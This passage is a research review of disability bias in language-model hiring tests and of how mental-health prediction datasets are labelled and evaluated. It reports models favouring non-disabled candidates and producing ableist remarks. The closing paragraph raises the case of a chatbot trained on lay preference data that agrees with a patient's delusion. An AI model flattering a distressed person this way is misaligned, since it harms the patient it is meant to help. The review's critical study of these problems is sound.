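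### Tests of language models

Since 2019, employers have begun using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to screen applicants. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave five models three candidates to choose from, all with the same name, race, gender and qualifications. One candidate reported a disability, one reported none and one declined to answer. In about 102,000 trials covering 16 occupations, every model chose the candidate who reported no disability most often. GPT-4o mini chose the candidate who declined to answer less often than the one who reported a disability, while Llama 3.2 and Mistral did the reverse. Mistral inferred in one explanation that the candidate without a disability "has built a career without needing accommodations."

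This supports the report's concern about disclosure and adds to it, because candidates who kept quiet were also penalized. But when three candidates are otherwise identical, even a slight preference can decide every choice, so the test does not show how much differences in qualifications would outweigh that preference. Newer models may also behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that an earlier preference for White applicants had disappeared or reversed in every model from 2024 onward.

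In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss a candidate, and checked each for eight kinds of harm, such as treating the person as a diversity token. At least one harm appeared in 99.7 percent of conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3 percent when the profile mentioned no disability or other identity. The measure is broad enough to count the remark that with the right tools disabled people "can be just as productive as anyone else", and it does not include who gets the job. A more specific result supports the report's claim that disability can't be studied on its own. Three of the harms, including tokenism, rose by 10 to 51 percent on average when the disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalized gender or caste, but by only 6 percent for men and members of a dominant caste.

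*DisaBench*, by Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) of Microsoft, is the most direct test of the report's argument about variety. More than 100 disabled people took part in workshops that informed its categories of harm, and disabled contributors could veto any category. The researchers put 175 prompts to three models. Some were hostile, and others were everyday questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Two members of a four-person panel with experience of disability judged each of the 525 responses, and a fifth person settled disagreements.

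| Prompts | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| All | 23.6% |
| About vision | 37.3% |
| About hearing or speech | 30.0% |
| About neurodiversity or learning | 17.5% |

The researchers wrote many of the prompts to provoke harm, so 23.6 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use. The differences between the rows matter more, since a single score for "disability" would have hidden them. The judges disagreed on 27.2 percent of responses, and their agreement on whether a response expressed pity was barely above chance. This fits the report's view that disabled people are too varied for one person, or one label, to represent them all.

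Two automated filters caught only 1 and 2 percent of the harmful responses, and Kim and colleagues conclude that this kind of evaluation needs people with relevant experience of disability. Other results suggest that these people don't need to do all of the judging. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) showed disabled participants comments on ableist language, some written by GPT-4o and others by trained members of the disability community. The participants agreed with both equally and preferred the AI's comments, though they valued the emotional depth of the human ones. Phutane and colleagues found that a language model could apply their eight categories, which experts with experience of disability had helped define, with good accuracy.

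Control is harder to measure, but interviews give some idea of it in practice. For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 job seekers who felt that hiring software misrepresented them. The job seekers used their own tools to get past the screening and taught one another how it worked. Some refused to deal with certain systems, which kept them from being misread but can mean giving up the chance at a job.

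## Predicting mental illness from essays and social media posts

Unlike the job seekers in that study, who knew that software was assessing them, people whose school essays or social media posts end up in a mental health dataset may never find out. In *Disordering Datasets*, Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas (2022) examined three such datasets as part of the Algorithmic Care Project to learn what the makers assumed about mental illness and how well those assumptions fit the lives of people who have it.

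### How a model learns from labeled text

To build a model that detects depression, researchers first collect texts and label each one, for example as "depressed" or "not depressed." The label may come from a doctor's diagnosis, a questionnaire score or the writer's own statement. The program predicts a label for each text, compares it with the assigned one and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, it has learned patterns that go with the label, such as more frequent swearing.

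The researchers then test the model on labeled texts it has not seen. Precision is the share of flagged texts that have the label, and recall is the share of texts with the label that the model flags. F1, a common score, combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. A dataset and task that many teams work on becomes a benchmark, and the best score on it counts as the state of the art.

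These scores all measure agreement with the labels. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark and still be wrong about patients if the labels record something other than illness, as they did in the Obermeyer study.

### The Workshop's datasets

Mathur and colleagues studied an annual meeting of computer scientists, psychiatrists and psychologists that they call the Workshop. Each year its organizers release a dataset for a competition, the "Collective Challenge," in which teams from universities and companies try to build the most accurate model. Mathur and colleagues use pseudonyms for both the meeting and the competition because they are criticizing common practice rather than particular people.

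The three authors applied for access to the datasets, read them independently and then compared notes. They first discussed technical matters, such as what each column contained and how much cleaning the files needed, and then what each item had meant in its original setting and how the datasets' makers had turned it into data. They also read the instructions, ethics applications, websites and research papers connected with each dataset. This kind of close reading can expose an assumption behind a label, but it can't show how often that assumption leads to a wrong prediction.

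The School Essay dataset holds more than 10,000 essays that British children wrote in the 1960s, plus more than 4,000 that participants wrote at about age 50. The children had half an hour to write about how they imagined their lives at 25. Teachers rated each child's behavior at age 11, with higher scores meaning more signs of a problem. A second scale measured psychological distress at four points in adulthood. Competitors had to predict both sets of scores from the childhood essays.

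Two of the children had fathers in skilled manual jobs, so the dataset puts them in the same social class. One wrote about fishing and joining the navy and has a score of 4. The other wrote about nursing, keeping fish and drawing pictures and has a score of 57. Mathur and colleagues saw nothing in the essays to explain the gap. They argue that teachers without specialized training could easily have taken poverty as a sign of a troubled child. They also point out that a father's occupation is a crude measure of class, since it ignores the mother's pay, the family's ethnicity and the size of the household.

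This pair of children is weak evidence for the argument about poverty, because both have the same class label. Comparing all the children's scores by father's occupation would have been a better test. The dataset includes both, but the paper reports no such comparison. Seeing no pattern in two essays also doesn't rule out a faint one across thousands.

A stronger objection is that the model is trained on how children wrote in the 1960s and what their teachers considered bad behavior, but would have to assess children who write and live differently. Its makers nevertheless suggested that such models could be most valuable where detailed assessments are costly, though those places may also have the fewest specialists to catch a mistake.

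The Reddit dataset covers 10,000 users and 1.5 million posts. It includes people who had posted in a forum about suicidal thoughts, and their posts elsewhere on the site. Experts rated the degree of risk using a standard rubric, and the task was to predict their rating. The makers wanted a degree of risk rather than a yes or no because understaffed clinics have to decide whom to see first.

Many people in this data already knew they were depressed and suicidal. They had looked for help and described therapy they couldn't afford, drugs that hadn't worked and clinicians they didn't trust. They would learn nothing new from a risk score, and it wouldn't help them get treatment unless an appointment was available.

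This is the paper's most persuasive finding, although the choice of forum partly explains it. Most people who post there have already recognized their distress, so the data can't show how many others have not. This is also a problem for the makers of an early warning system, which would be most useful to those others.

The Twitter dataset contains 600 users, with up to 3,000 tweets from each. Some users had stated that they had depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and a person checked that these statements were not jokes. The task was to predict the condition from a user's tweets. Because both conditions vary with age and gender, the dataset's creators compared these users with others of the same age and gender. Many accounts were anonymous, so software estimated both traits. It estimated that one self-described Vietnam veteran was about 33.6 years old, which is too young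 to have fought in that war.

Such an error can spoil the comparison. If the makers match a man in his sixties with someone who is actually 33, a model may appear to detect PTSD when it has only learned to tell old from young. The paper gives this one case and no error rate. Mathur and colleagues also found that the dataset overrepresented people who tweeted often and that some accounts behaved like bots, though an older way of recording retweets might explain this. People who would never disclose a diagnosis online are missing from the labeled cases.

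### "Deleting the social"

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied the developers of early medical AI, wrote that their work "deletes the social." Mathur and colleagues apply her phrase to these datasets. The Workshop's researchers treated mental illness as a signal to extract from noise, on the theory that people who are ill use language differently. The noise they left out included a teacher's prejudices, a community's style of joking and the search for affordable care that led someone to an online forum. Mathur and colleagues argue that these omissions make prediction look useful even where the people concerned can't get treatment.

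The paper further argues that such datasets "disorder" the experience of illness by forcing it into psychiatric categories that patient groups have long disputed. Its title uses the same word to mean examining the people who built a dataset and challenging their assumptions. The authors admit that they struggled with the term and worried that readers might think it legitimized the idea of disorder.

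Every measurement leaves something out, including the questionnaires doctors use to diagnose depression. An omission is a flaw in a dataset if it changes whom the model flags or what happens to them. Mathur and colleagues give good reasons to expect both effects, but they measured neither the models' errors nor any harm to patients. They also studied only one research community. Company datasets are usually secret and US privacy law protects clinical ones, so the paper has little direct evidence about either.

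The datasets' makers had tried to remove usernames, web addresses and other identifying details, and they made researchers sign agreements before using the data. The makers of the Reddit dataset also involved the American Association of Suicidology so that experts could oversee its use. Notes supplied with the datasets often included calls for randomized trials before anyone used the models in a clinic. Mathur and colleagues credited these precautions but found that the discussion of ethics rarely went beyond privacy. They also found no evidence that patients had taken part in the research.

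### The case for early detection

Clinicians are scarce, and a patient's condition can worsen between appointments, a period some researchers call the "clinical whitespace." The paper quotes Coppersmith and colleagues, who add that clinicians can't always rely on patients to disclose suicidal thoughts. They weigh the right to privacy against a "moral imperative to act on information that saves lives," and they would let people choose whether to be monitored.

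Data & Society's *Building the Moral Infrastructure of Mental Health AI* describes a related norm in academic digital psychiatry, where researchers increasingly consider sensor data more reliable than what patients say about themselves. The Reddit posts are a reason for caution, because many of the writers clearly described what was wrong and what they had been unable to get.

Mathur and colleagues reply that finding people is often not the main difficulty. The shortage of clinicians that motivates screening also limits what screening can achieve. According to notes from one Collective Challenge, even correct alerts could produce an "overwhelming number of new cases requiring intervention." Voluntary monitoring also fits poorly with the makers' interest in people who do not realize anyone is checking their posts for signs of illness.

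This reply is convincing in the case of someone who has spent months looking for a psychiatrist. It is less convincing for a person who has told nobody, or whose doctor has missed the signs, because an alert might lead to treatment. Screening could also include help, as in the Jackson plan, where one organization would follow up on each referral. Researchers would need to compare outcomes for people with and without screening to settle the question, and the paper reports no such trial.

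Mathur and colleagues conclude that involving patients in design will not fix every mismatch. Where AI systems harm patient communities, they write, "not designing or undesigning may be the only way forward." The paper does not establish that any model trained on the three datasets has caused such harm, so it gives reason to consider abandoning such systems without proving that any particular one should be abandoned. Its reasoning would apply most clearly to a system that secretly monitors people and offers no treatment to those it flags. *The Divergence Hypothesis* (2026), an audit of biased labels in this field, takes a less drastic position and would require oversight by clinicians, informed consent and careful risk management for any system that detects distress in social media posts.

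### Labels and validation since 2022

A much larger review, *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources* by Gong, Dai and colleagues, suggests that the problems with labels extend well beyond the Workshop. It covered 229 datasets published from 2001 to 2025. Most relied on users' own disclosures, membership in an online community or other indirect signs, and only a minority used manual checks or clinicians' ratings. The resulting errors are systematic, because willingness to disclose an illness varies with stigma and access to care. Most tasks also required only a yes-or-no answer, although clinicians need to know how severe a condition is and how it is changing. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) is more positive and describes the range of labeling methods, which include clinicians' ratings, as increasingly sophisticated.

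Language models have made labeling much cheaper, but the results depend heavily on what the model is asked to find. For *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) had Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, label more than 18,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The model looked for writers who disclosed their own suicidal thoughts and, in a separate task, for those who disclosed mental distress more generally. Two people then labeled a sample independently and settled their disagreements together.

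| | Suicidal thoughts | Mental distress |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 276 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 36 | 42 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2 | 110 |
| Missed | 29 | 1 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 27.6% |
| Recall | 55.4% | 97.7% |

The model missed almost half the posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts. In the distress task, it wrongly flagged advocacy, metaphors and remarks about other people. Chhetri and colleagues warn that a second model trained on the distress labels can still get a high score, because the broad category is easy to reproduce. Their human check is also limited because neither annotator had clinical training and the two agreed only moderately about distress. A newer model might label the posts better, but the researchers would still need people to check its labels.

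*MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese dataset covering seven disorders, reports a precision of 95.8 percent for its language model's labels on posts where the human checkers were unanimous. The checkers judged whether a post mentioned evidence such as a diagnosis, medication or hospital treatment. They could not check whether the writer was ill, and the paper makes clear that the figure does not measure diagnostic accuracy. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) used votes among several language models to label messages from public Telegram groups. Voting can reduce random mistakes but offers less protection against mistakes the models share.

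Clinicians' labels are better grounded but also have problems. In *Before the Labels*, Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers turn hospital records into datasets about suicidal behavior. Often one person assigns a single label to an entire hospital stay, even though the notes it covers can differ in timing and certainty, and some can even deny a risk. Garg and colleagues conclude that such labels record what clinicians judged and wrote down, and that researchers should not treat them as fact about a patient's intentions.

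Medical records contain other judgments that a model could learn. In *Care Frictions* (2022), Burgess, Kaziunas and a co-author question the label "noncompliant," which health workers apply to patients who do not follow medical advice. Beltrán, Cronholm and Bartels, in *Adherence Labeling*, illustrate the problem with a Black woman who loses her insurance and halves her insulin to make it last. Her doctor blames "nonadherence," and later clinicians wrongly assume she is not trying. American clinicians can record noncompliance as a billable diagnosis. Beltrán and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians used the code disproportionately for Black and poorer diabetic patients even though their blood sugar was well controlled. A model that learned to predict this code would partly be predicting which patients doctors distrust. Beltrán and colleagues suggest that clinicians state the cause,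 as in "low medication use due to underinsurance," rather than simply drop such terms, because records should identify people who need more support.

A test can exaggerate a model's ability even when the labels are good. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines a popular family of datasets made from recorded interviews. Their test sets are small, so researchers can adjust a model until it happens to do well on them. If researchers divide the recordings by question instead of by person, the same speaker can appear in both the training and test data. The model may then score well by recognizing the speaker rather than detecting depression.

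Some recent evidence supports the makers' central idea. In *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026), researchers trained models only on synthetic explanations of questionnaire answers, then tested them on real people's language. The models identified clinically depressed speakers more often than chance, so at least some signs of depression carry over from one setting to another. But beating chance is a low standard for a medical tool. The models did poorly on anxiety in diaries, and several features of language pointed in opposite directions in different kinds of text, which supports Mathur and colleagues' warning about removing words from their context.

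### From detection to conversation

In 2022, a team that wanted to detect suicide risk usually needed thousands of labeled examples. Now it can describe the risk levels to a general language model and ask for a rating. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested this approach on 516 posts that a single clinician had rated for severity. The automated moderation tools in the test reached an average F1 of only 0.395 across the levels. A language model with clinically grounded instructions did better without additional training. However, the instructions, rating guide and labels had shared authorship, so the improvement may partly reflect how well the model followed one person's definitions.

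Prompting removes much of the need for training labels, but researchers still need trustworthy labels to test the results. The model's own tendencies can also affect its ratings. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) states this problem in its title.

Language models have also widened the task from detecting illness to talking with people who may be ill. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026) surveys this change, though it still lists Reddit datasets from 2017 and 2019 among the field's resources. A chatbot can respond to someone in distress without first diagnosing them, but its replies still depend on human judgments, because developers commonly train chatbots on preference data, a record of which replies people liked best. In *When AI Colludes*, Tahseen (2026) proposes making the clinical reliability of training and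 preference data a criterion for trustworthy AI. A rater with no clinical knowledge might prefer a warm reply that agrees with a patient's delusion, and a model trained on that choice could learn to give such replies.
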